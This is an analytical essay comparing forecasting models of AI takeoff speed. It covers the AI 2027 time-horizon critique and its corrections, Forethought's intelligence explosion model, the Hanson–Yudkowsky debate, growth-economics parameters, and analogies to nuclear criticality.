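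This answer is correct and points to the source of the oddity. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon follows the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the time horizon and p is about 1.15. In that equation, lowering A with k fixed lengthens the doubling time. The simulation took the starting horizon and the starting doubling time as separate inputs, so the Reddit user could change one without changing the other.

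The example still shows that the forecast is sensitive to α. The date of the singularity depends only on T and α, and Lifland and Jurkovic had given α a single value rather than a range. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the singularity moves from 45 months away to 90, and the wait for a ten-year horizon grows from 37 months to 51. Lifland added a range for α in an update that May.

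### Six curves through the same points

METR's graph had only eleven data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters, and saw almost no difference in how well they fitted. The curve with shrinking doubling times gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the one with a steadily rising growth rate gave a horizon of a few months at the same date.

The critique then compares the second of these curves with five others, each with a story about which points to trust. It gives the date when each of the six reaches the two forecasters' thresholds.

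| Curve | Jurkovic's six weeks | Lifland's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with Jurkovic's median settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Steadily rising growth rate | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at ten hours | never | never |

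titotal endorses none of these. The fastest curve fits the early points badly, and its imagined defender dismisses them as too small to count. But the forecasters had also left points out: a graph they published omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons they considered too short to be meaningful.

The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that many lines fit the data, so it bases its choice of curve on two conceptual arguments. The first, which METR's researchers had already made, is that an AI that can do everything human experts do, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential. The second is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, whereas short tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge. An AI that gets better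 at these general skills would therefore improve on all long tasks together.

titotal doubts the second argument because far more tutorials and worked examples exist for short tasks than for long ones, and current AI learns from examples. The first argument is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns the far end of the curve, and the forecast needs the stretch between 15 minutes and ten years. Lifland later tested his own intuitions about that stretch. Without knowing what his answers would imply, he estimated how much harder some doublings were than others. Comparing hours with weeks, his answers implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, and comparing weeks with years, 30% less. By his own judgement, then, the 10% rule was too aggressive at short horizons and too cautious at long ones. He looked for a better function that was equally simple and did not find one, so the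 successor model kept the same type of curve, with a median of 8% less effort for each doubling.

### Errors in the code and the graph

To test the forecasting model, titotal ran it backwards and compared the result with the past. The model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%.

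The AI Futures Project traced the mismatch to a bug. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 today and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of the two multipliers, √(1.1 × 8.5), which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the extra speed, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The model had greatly overestimated AI's help in the years before the superhuman coder. Fixing this line of code pushed the median date back by nine months, making it later.

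The presentation also had problems. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. *Response to titotal’s critique* points out that the write-up gave those dates and a reason for departing from the fit, but concedes that the write-up should have been clearer.

A widely shared graph contained a more serious error. It showed time horizons rising along what readers took to be the model's prediction, with new AI systems landing close to the line. The line actually came from a rough sketch that used a different rate of shrinkage and had its own bug. The forecasters apologised, but noted that the sketch rose faster during 2025 than the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the new systems would have looked like stronger support if the graph had shown that path.

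### The case for publishing a rough model

titotal's deeper objection is to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". A physicist wants a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before acting on it, and this one had neither. titotal declined to offer a replacement, expecting that it would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

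The forecasters reply that people can't put off decisions affected by AI until better evidence arrives. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive at the start and pays off over decades. That person can estimate the chance that AI will transform the job market before the investment pays off. Refusing to estimate it still means acting on an assumption, because enrolling as if AI were irrelevant assumes that the change is far away, and avoiding long commitments assumes that it might be near. The forecasters therefore think "vibes+modeling" is better than intuition alone. They compare AI 2027 to the American military's war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which leave the players less surprised by whatever happens, even though nobody expects the games to predict the war.

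They also accept the advice to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, but argue that a plan isn't robust if it fails when AI automates research in 2027. They add that following the advice requires some idea of how likely the possibilities are, because an equal chance in each of the next thousand years would call for very different preparations from a serious chance within five.

In the comments under titotal's post, Ben West asked which less shoddy model he should use for his own decisions. Others answered that a bad model can be worse than none. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that Soviet output would overtake America's. The same commenter cited a paper on government debt that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Gregory Lewis suggested keeping many models, including some in which progress stalls,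 and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight.

The law school argument shows that everyone acts on some forecast, but not that this model improved anyone's forecast. For that, the model's errors would have to be smaller than those of the intuition it supplemented. The better defence is that publication made the errors correctable. A stranger with the code found a nine-month mistake in two months, and nobody could have found a mistake like that in Lifland's intuition.

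### Corrections and grades

The project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. After it addressed all the problems they raised and made a few small improvements of its own, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Critics can argue that a forecast that moves by more than two years because of errors alone was much less certain than its authors believed. Defenders can reply that 30% is still a high probability for an event of this size, and that a government that would prepare for a 55% chance should probably prepare for a 30% chance too.

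*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened, and estimated that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. An update in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

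The most relevant result here is the growth in time horizons, which was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulated path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the misdrawn graph. The first figure supports a curve that titotal considered unjustified. It is weaker support for the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, because an exponential curve would have looked much the same over so short a period. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, and 65% is one of several possible averages of those grades. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider a worse measure.

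Stretching the scenario to match progress at 65% of the predicted pace moves its takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### Four lines of code

A similar argument took place over a much smaller model. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The results depend on the initial speed-up from automating research, the returns to software research (r), and the distance to the limits of software.

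A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the model was "far more detailed than its inputs are known". Davidson answered that the model was four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it estimated the inputs from several angles. The commenter accepted this but criticised the estimates. For example, the paper supposed that better data could make learning at least 3 times and perhaps 300 times as efficient, and the commenter asked why not three thousand or three million times. Half of the inputs to one estimate of the initial speed-up came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. The commenter feared that forty pages of equations and simulations would make casual readers think the numbers rested on much more evidence than they did.

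Davidson removed the word "exactly" from a claim about the size of the explosion, added warnings about guesswork, and agreed that his range for the distance to the limits was too narrow. But he still maintained that the paper contained evidence about the size of an explosion. Ten years of recent progress is roughly a ten-billionfold gain in efficiency, which few technologies have ever achieved, and r could easily fall below 1 along the way.

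Another reader added up the paper's figures for how far software could improve beyond the human brain and found that the upper end came to 14 orders of magnitude, not the paper's 12. Davidson, who had already rounded the 12 down to 10 because it looked extreme, reran the model with 16. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one hardly changed, but the chance of compressing ten years into one rose from about 15% to about 25%. The chance of more than fifteen years of progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

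The rerun settles part of the dispute. The commenter was right about the very large explosions, whose probability depends heavily on a number that Davidson obtained by asking people to guess, but the objection has little force against the three-year result. Nor is it a reason to expect a small explosion, since allowing for more uncertainty about the limits made the extreme outcomes more likely. The calculation also revealed which of the two headline results depended on its worst input. A plain guess would not have done so, although a third commenter had argued that guessing would be more honest because a calculation is only as accurate as its worst input.

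### Structural error

All these simulations draw their inputs at random from ranges to account for uncertainty about the numbers in an equation. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices*, examine what happens when the equation itself is slightly wrong, which they call structural model error. If an equation is right but sensitive to its starting point, a forecaster can give probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single prediction. Frigg and colleagues argue that this approach fails for nonlinear models with even a slight structural error, because the probabilities may mislead anyone who acts on them.

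A small calculation shows how. Suppose a forecaster believes that a population, measured as a share of its maximum, changes each year according to

x → 4x(1 − x)

while the real population follows

x → 4x(1 − x)(1 − 0.01x)

In any one year the two rules differ by at most 1%. The forecaster knows that the population starts between 0.299 and 0.301, and runs the model from many values in that range. After six years the simulated populations are between 0.26 and 0.39, while the real population is between 0.53 and 0.63. All the simulations are wrong, even though the forecaster allowed for uncertainty about the starting point.

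One such case doesn't show how common the problem is. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, presume that the argument targets at least some climate modelling, and distinguish two very different readings of how far it reaches. Winsberg and various co-authors have continued to dismiss the worry as unfounded. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, insist that structural error limits probability forecasts in principle if a model is structurally unstable, which roughly means that small changes to its equations can change the kind of behaviour it produces. The disagreement is largely about how often the models scientists use are structurally unstable.

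Takeoff forecasters don't need to wait for the philosophers to settle this, because their models fail in a simpler way. A mistake in the shape of the growth equation can make every simulation too early or every simulation too late, even though the equation is not chaotic like the population rule. Suppose a forecaster assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and that the first takes between four and five months. The simulations then reach a ten-year horizon after 33 to 41 months. If every doubling in fact takes as long as the first, the horizon is reached after 65 to 81 months.

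Lifland and Jurkovic partly guarded against this by giving weight to three shapes of curve, which is more than many modellers do. But in all three, the time per doubling either changes by a fixed percentage with each doubling or stays the same. None of them has a ceiling or the steadily rising growth rate that titotal proposed.

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model land*, recommend basing decisions on the best estimate of the real quantity instead of the best output of an imperfect simulation. Lifland did something like this in April 2025. His two models gave 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast was 2030, mostly because he expected factors missing from the models to cause delays. This adjustment was sensible, but it means that the last two or three years of the forecast came from his judgement and not from the simulation. As titotal complained, the write-up hardly explained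 that judgement.

### Which charges apply more widely

The bug in the research speed-up, the unused RE-Bench fit, the misdrawn graph and the fixed value of α are faults of this forecast only. The successor model replaced or corrected all of them, and they give no reason to distrust Kwa's equations or Forethought's. Similarly, the nanosecond example is an objection only to simulations in which the starting level and the starting doubling time can vary independently.

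The criticism that the model has too many parameters for the data applies to any large model, but using fewer parameters doesn't make up for what we don't know. Forethought's four lines of code avoided the complexity that titotal disliked but still depended on a guess about the limits of software.

Every takeoff model faces the problem of which curve to choose, and evidence from 2026 has reduced that problem only slightly. The fastest of titotal's six curves has already proved wrong, since in August Kokotajlo still expected the slightly weaker Automated Coder to be more than a year away. METR's long-run pace, a doubling every seven months, now looks too slow. At that pace, horizons would grow a little over threefold in a year, but they grew eightfold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The model's assumption that AI would noticeably speed up research before it could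 do all the coding looks more plausible after METR's November assessment of Anthropic, but the assessment does not support Lifland's particular formula.

By November the project's newer forecasts had returned to 2027, close to the uncorrected model's original forecast. The bug had exaggerated a speed-up, which happened to offset other settings that were too cautious, and nobody could have known in 2025 that the errors would cancel.

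AI 2027's prediction that each doubling will take less time than the last remains untested. An eightfold rise in a year fits its curve, which gives 7.7 without any help from automation, but also fits a constant doubling time of four months. Starting from a time horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025, AI 2027's curve reaches about 12 hours in December 2026, while an exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time reaches about 5 hours. The measurements are so rough that a factor of two is hard to detect. By the end of 2027 the curves will be almost fortyfold apart, at about 1,500 hours and 40 hours. But when the AI Futures Project wrote its reply, the longest tasks in METR's collection took people about 30 hours, so distinguishing the curves will require tests that take people months to complete.

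## Models borrowed from economics

People who argue about the curve of AI progress rarely ask why it should be a power law. The assumption comes from economics. Ord points out that economists usually model increasing or diminishing returns by raising a quantity to a power, whereas the computer scientists who modelled an intelligence explosion before them were more flexible. Growth economists wrote their equations for whole economies, so applying them to a laboratory staffed by AI systems needs justification. The best debate about what would count as justification took place in 2008.

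### Vetted abstractions

Late that year the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In the posts, collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), they soon began debating how anyone could know this.

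Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar. In 1962 he proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better ones, and in 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that the team fell short because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. He asked why a self-improving AI should be more plausible than UberTool.

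Yudkowsky thought that comparing Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI was a mere surface analogy. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson replied that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. An abstraction keeps some features and drops the rest, and should be judged by whether it suits the question. Hanson argued that growth economics suits questions about self-improving AI because it already deals with systems whose growth speeds up when a new feedback loop opens, and because thousands of researchers have tested its concepts over decades.

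"Test Near, Apply Far" turns this into a rule. If a physicist explained the vast voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter, we would want to find or make some of that matter nearby before believing the explanation. New theories are easy to invent, so Hanson wanted each one tested on familiar cases first: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." He repeated the demand years later in "Vet Abstractions", calling it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

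Hanson based his own forecast on four past jumps to a faster mode of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred from their statistics that the next jump would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling in a week to a month. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half.

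### Underconstrained abstractions

Yudkowsky answered that somebody has to choose the abstraction, and that the choice usually depends on picturing how the thing works. Hanson had said that a hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry in a tool kit. A thin pin ten feet long, however, would be a great nuisance to carry despite its small volume. We only notice that shape matters when we imagine putting the pin in the tool kit.

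Past data may also fit several abstractions equally well. Yudkowsky's example in "Underconstrained Abstractions" was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It could describe progress per calendar year, per dollar invested, or per hour of human thought. All the data come from a period when human brains ran at a constant speed, so they fit the calendar-year and human-thought readings equally well. These two readings give different predictions once researchers run on the chips they design. If computing speed doubles every 18 months by the calendar, it rises fourfold in three years. If it instead doubles after every 18 months of researchers' thinking time, and the researchers speed up with the chips, each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the last, and computing speed becomes infinite after three years.

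He made a similar complaint about a theory of growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones three at a time. With N ideas there are N!/(3!(N − 3)!) combinations, so a hundred ideas give 161,700. The theory's conclusion depends only on there being more possible ideas than people to explore them. Any other formula with that property would fit the data equally well, so the theory's success is not evidence for this one.

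"The Weak Inside View" sets out Yudkowsky's alternative. For a moon rocket, whose parts are all predictable, we can calculate the outcome. For an ordinary project, we predict better by looking at how long similar projects took. For something new, he thought we could only picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the support strongly favours one side. For example, if engineers thought a million times faster, technology should improve faster, but he would not say by how much.

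This is a good reply to Hanson's rule. Testing on familiar cases can eliminate bad abstractions, but it cannot distinguish between two whose predictions differ only when the researchers themselves change. Hanson's warning still applies to Yudkowsky's next argument. Yudkowsky argued that once an AI's output feeds back into its own improvement, in effect replacing y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y), progress should either fizzle out or explode, since a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. This is too strong. In the software equation, a thousandfold gain takes roughly three to five years over a range of exponents on both sides of the threshold, so a gradual takeoff does not require fine tuning.

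Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's method has a good record so far. Hanson guessed that software copies of scanned human brains would arrive before AI built in other ways. Yudkowsky thought researchers were unlikely to push AI smoothly towards human ability without the AI improving itself, and said that if they did, it would count somewhat against him.

### Yudkowsky's attempt at a formal answer

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) takes its main objection from economics. While the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation, economists observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. This suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by allowing higher inflation. But when the Federal Reserve stopped holding inflation down, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted.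 In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued more generally that a pattern measured under one policy may not hold under another, because policy affects the behaviour that produces the pattern. This is now called the Lucas critique. Lucas proposed modelling the underlying causes that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, which economists call microfoundations.

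Yudkowsky applied this to a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, whose graph extended Moore's law past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil said superintelligence would provide the means to keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, because the pace of chip improvement depends on the engineers.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the debate write down its beliefs as curves linking effort to results, and specify which historical facts would rule out which curves. Some people think, for example, that each further step in intelligence takes exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky argued against this view by citing human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Hanson had objected in 2008 that the fourfold difference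 in brain size between chimpanzees and humans was much too small to show whether returns diminish. With explicit curves, he and Yudkowsky could have calculated how large a difference would be enough. Yudkowsky also wanted to keep every curve that survived the evidence, instead of picking the best fit, so that the forecast would be as uncertain as the evidence warranted.

The paper leaves this problem open and acknowledges that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. Most researchers who later built formal models started from Jones's idea-production equation. They answered Yudkowsky's question, but with the kind of tool Hanson had recommended.

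### Where the parameters come from

The two exponents to measure in that equation are λ, how strongly progress responds to extra researchers, and β, how quickly ideas get harder to find. The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. It finds that across many industries, products and firms, the number of researchers has risen while research productivity has fallen sharply. Keeping Moore's law going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

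This sounds like bad news for an intelligence explosion, but it isn't necessarily. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of the research workforce. In about 45 years, at one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 22 times. Each doubling of researchers therefore went with about five doublings of density, which makes r about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Ideas can get much harder to find without getting harder fast enough to stop the loop. (A loop that runs through chips also has to wait for factories, which this ratio leaves out.)

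The ratio is only as accurate as the count of researchers, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes how difficult that count is. For progress in computer chess, one could count the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count starts near zero, so it usually grows much faster and gives a lower r. Spending is no easier to use, since doubling a research budget may partly raise researchers' wages. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and Bloom and his co-authors gave up on measuring progress in lighting because they could not work out whose research to include.

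Output is also hard to measure. Economists infer an economy's productivity from a model, and a different model gives a different history of productivity. For software, the modeller has to decide whether A stands for a measured quantity, its logarithm or its exponential. Erdil and colleagues recommend the version for which steady exponential growth in research eventually produces steady exponential growth in A. This convention is sensible, but it means the modeller chooses the scale partly to suit the equation.

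A useful measure of research effort should at least fit the data better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean that extra researchers make no difference to progress. Their most worrying finding is that often no available measure does. Research obviously matters, so this failure shows only how uninformative the data are. But λ is also the exponent through which AI researchers would speed up progress, so these data are often not enough to tell whether the feedback loop exists.

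Published estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier studies of national economies and patents, in which the exponent on research effort, λ, ranges from 0.10 to 0.85 and the exponent on existing knowledge, 1 − β, ranges from 0.02 to 1.44. At the lowest value of 1 − β, ideas get harder to find almost as fast as knowledge grows, while at the highest they get easier to find. Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40 for λ is above the range in these studies.

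### Davidson's model as a test

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is old enough to be a partial test of this approach. It combines idea-production equations for chips and software with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, which Davidson took from the economic cases he thought most similar. It has sixteen main parameters and about fifty minor ones. With Davidson's best guesses, AI becomes able to do a fifth of all cognitive work in about 2036 and all of it in about 2040, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

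Kwa noted that with newer figures for computing power and algorithms, the same equations give a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the inputs account for the whole shift of about a decade. Davidson assumed that training AGI with the methods of the time would take about 10^36 calculations. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an error of a factor of a thousand in that one number moves the date by three years, and growth theory can't correct the error.

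The model's other main result, that progress speeds up sharply as AI takes over research, depends less on any single input than the date does. Most changes to the inputs move the date but don't remove the acceleration. The acceleration disappears only if extra researchers add almost nothing, if the work AI can't do delays nearly everything else, or if many inputs are set to the model's conservative values at once. It still depends on the model's particular equations.

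Better inputs also don't fix mistakes in a model's structure. Davidson's code uses a single number, the gap between the computation needed to automate 20% of tasks and 100% of them, to space out every other level of automation. If the hardest tasks turn out to need a thousand times more computation than we thought, and the 20% level doesn't change, the gap widens and the code stretches the whole scale. Automating the first 5% of tasks then takes about a twelfth as much computation as before. In the model, investment in AI surges once AI can do 6% of cognitive work, so the higher estimate for the hardest tasks brings the surge forward by about two and a half years, though there is no reason to expect this in the real world.

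Changing one parameter of a model while holding the others fixed can mislead us about the world. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means that AGI arrives earlier. This is true in the model if only the gap changes. But evidence that takeoff will be slow, such as unexpected bottlenecks in the later tasks, would also be a reason to think that AI substitutes poorly for human researchers, and changing both parameters can make AGI arrive later.

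The updated date is close to other recent forecasts, but this does not show that the growth equations are right either, because their distinctive prediction is about what happens when AI does most of the research.

### Researchers who can be copied

In Jones's theory, more researchers means more people, each of whom takes decades to raise and educate. An AI company can copy one trained researcher as many times as its chips allow. In a rough calculation of Davidson's, 20,000 people double the quality of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 years of work. He supposes that by the time of AGI the next doubling is a hundred times harder and takes 4 million years of work. A hundred million AI researchers, each as productive as a person, would finish in about two weeks if none of their effort were wasted. (Davidson's own figure is about a month.)

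Copies of one system may all miss the same things, so the millionth copy could add much less than a millionth person would. The parameter λ allows for duplicated effort, but economists measured it on people with different training and ideas.

Yudkowsky criticised the same assumption in Hanson's model of an economy where computers run copies of human minds. The model assumed that extra computing power would be used only to run more copies, but Yudkowsky thought it would be better used to run faster, larger or better-designed minds. A fast processor can do the work of ten slow ones by switching between their tasks, but ten slow ones can't always do the work of a fast one. Hanson replied that leaving important factors out of a model is reasonable and that "it is usually impossible not to do so". Yudkowsky agreed, but argued that these omissions all made Hanson's forecast too slow.

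His argument supports Ord's view of efficiency models as a lower bound. But the copies' shared blind spots count against this view, so the bound holds only if better minds make up for them.

### Parameters that change with the workforce

The Lucas critique applies to λ and β as much as to Moore's law, because both numbers depend on researchers' choices. While skilled labour is scarce, a laboratory picks projects that use it sparingly and organises its teams to match. If research labour became almost free, the laboratory would pick different projects, and λ might shift as the Phillips curve did. A modest fall in λ would take r below 1.

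A defender can argue that β, at least, is closer to a microfoundation, because how hard the next improvement is to find depends mostly on the problem, which does not change when AI starts working on it. This is plausible, although researchers may explore different parts of a problem, some of which may be easier than others. A more practical defence is that automation comes in stages. Economists learned about the shift in the Phillips curve after the policy had changed, but forecasters can measure λ again when AI does a quarter of the research, and again when it does half, provided the stages last long enough to take the measurements.

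The critique also applies to sceptics of takeoff who expect AI progress to continue at its usual pace, because they extrapolate from a pattern that human researchers produced.

### Far outside the data

In Davidson's calculation, the workforce grows 5,000-fold, from 20,000 to 100 million. That is twelve doublings, whereas the chip research workforce doubled about four times in 45 years. An exponent that fits the chip research data could be badly wrong over Davidson's larger range.

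The best general defence is Ord's point that a curve can work over a limited range even if it fails later. This is right, but it doesn't show where the range ends, which a forecaster has to decide before seeing the data.

Hanson used much more history. His four jumps in growth cover some 600 million years, so another jump is less of an extrapolation than it looks from inside the industrial era. The weakness of this approach is that the historical record doesn't determine which part of it is the right comparison. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that Kurzweil compared the arrival of superintelligence to Moore's law and Hanson compared it to farming and industry, while an online commenter put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of 0%.

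### Blanchard's five kinds of model

Economists have long faced such problems, and some have stopped expecting a single model to do everything. In 2018 Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, divided macroeconomic models into five classes with different purposes. One class, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, grew largely out of the Lucas critique and derives the behaviour of an economy from households and firms that plan ahead. Blanchard valued these models but didn't think every other model should have to meet their theoretical standards. The takeoff examples in the table are not his.

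| Class | Purpose | Nearest takeoff example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Make a deep theoretical point, with no attempt to match the data closely | Ord's theorem about generation times |
| DSGE | Trace the effects of a mechanism through a whole economy | *GATE*, with its single far-sighted planner |
| Policy | Estimate the effects of shocks and policies, with a close fit to data | None yet, though the AI Futures Model comes closest |
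| Toy | Give a quick first answer or make an argument clear | dA/dt = kA^p |
| Forecasting | Predict as accurately as possible, with or without theory | Extending the trend in uplift |

By this standard, the growth equation should leave out investors and chip factories, because it is a toy model. Using it to predict a date is a problem, however. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months is the kind of answer people expect from a forecasting model, but it comes from a toy model whose exponents nobody has tested on a workforce of machines.

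Forecasting models that extend the trend in uplift need almost no theory, and over the next few months they may well predict better than every other model in this section. But they depend entirely on a pattern from the period in which people still direct the research, so the Lucas critique applies fully to them. They are most likely to fail at the start of takeoff, when AI takes over directing the research.

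## Comparisons with chain reactions, epidemics, populations and climate

Some sciences have models of self-reinforcing growth that stay accurate after the growth starts. Before a new reactor is switched on, nuclear engineers can calculate how quickly it will gain power, and unlike economists, they don't worry that the numbers will change as the process speeds up. Writers on takeoff have borrowed criticality and control rods from nuclear physics and the reproduction number from epidemiology. The mathematics carries over easily, but researchers in each field trust their models for reasons that have little to do with the mathematics.

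### Chain reactions

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, M (physicists write it as k, which is already in use here), is the average number of splittings that each splitting causes in the next round. After n rounds the reaction is M^n times as strong as at the start. It dies away if M is below 1, grows if M is above 1, and runs steadily if M is exactly 1, a state physicists call critical.

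M describes growth per round, so the speed of growth also depends on how long a round takes, called the generation time. In a bomb, M is close to 2 and a round takes about ten billionths of a second. Eighty rounds, which take less than a millionth of a second, split about a kilogram of uranium. The core then blows itself apart, more neutrons escape, and M falls below 1. In a typical water-cooled reactor, a round takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. On that figure alone, an M of only 1.001 would multiply the power about 22,000-fold in one second.

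Delayed neutrons make reactors controllable. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission come from fragments that decay later, after 13 seconds on average. The rest, called prompt neutrons, appear at the moment of splitting. As long as M stays below about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can't keep the reaction growing by themselves, so its growth is limited by how quickly the delayed ones appear. At an M of 1.001, the power takes about 40 seconds to double, which gives operators time to push in control rods that absorb neutrons and lower M. Above 1.0065, the prompt neutrons are enough to keep the reaction growing, and the delayed ones no longer hold it back.

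Physicists measured these numbers in laboratories, and uranium nuclei behave the same way in a reactor. Physicists can also measure M while it is still safely below 1. If a source feeds neutrons into a pile of uranium and graphite, each one leads to 1/(1 − M) neutrons in total, which is 2 when M is 0.5, 10 when M is 0.9 and 100 when M is 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team took such readings in Chicago in 1942 as they stacked the first reactor layer by layer, so they knew in advance roughly which layer would make it critical. When they let M rise to about 1.0006, the neutron count doubled about every two minutes.

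### A reproduction number for AI research

Mikhail Burtsev applies similar reasoning to AI in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His counterpart of M is

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. If a gain could raise research productivity by 6%, half of that benefit reaches the next system, and the next improvement becomes 2% harder to find, then R is 1.5 and gains grow from one development cycle to the next.

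This threshold is not entirely new. Burtsev measures ability by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. On that scale, the software model of Chan and colleagues has λ in place of χa and β in place of σ. When AI does all the research, R is therefore the same quantity as r, the returns to software research.

If an improvement takes τ years to feed back into research and then produces R times the original gain, an extra gain can grow no faster than at a rate of ln(R)/τ, however many chips or researchers a company has. With an R of 1.39 and a delay of three months, a lead measured in doublings of software quality can double no faster than about every six months. Laboratories can also cross the threshold of R = 1 together, as two lumps of uranium can become critical when they are brought close to each other. If a gain at either of two laboratories reproduces 0.7 of itself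 at home and 0.4 at the other, each laboratory alone has an R of 0.7, but the pair has an R of 1.1.

A feedback loop can matter a great deal even if R never reaches the threshold of 1. In one such scenario of Burtsev's, the feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

The model's parameters are much less certain than the constants needed to design a reactor. Burtsev writes that a and two of the other parameters are "not presently constrained by direct empirical estimates", and he chooses values to illustrate different kinds of growth. In his scenarios, human-level AI lies halfway to the limit of current research methods and superintelligence lies 80% of the way. Raising a from 0.5 to 15 cuts the time between them from 53 years to less than six months.

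Fermi's method of measuring M while it was still below the threshold would also be hard to copy. His pile changed only when somebody added a layer. To measure R, a laboratory would have to make one improvement, hold staff and chips fixed, and follow the effects through several generations of models. Without such a measurement, there may be no clear warning, because a loop just above the threshold at first looks much like ordinary acceleration.

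### The control-rod comparison

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to wait for a set period before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. He expects it to keep self-improvement from "accelerating out of control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

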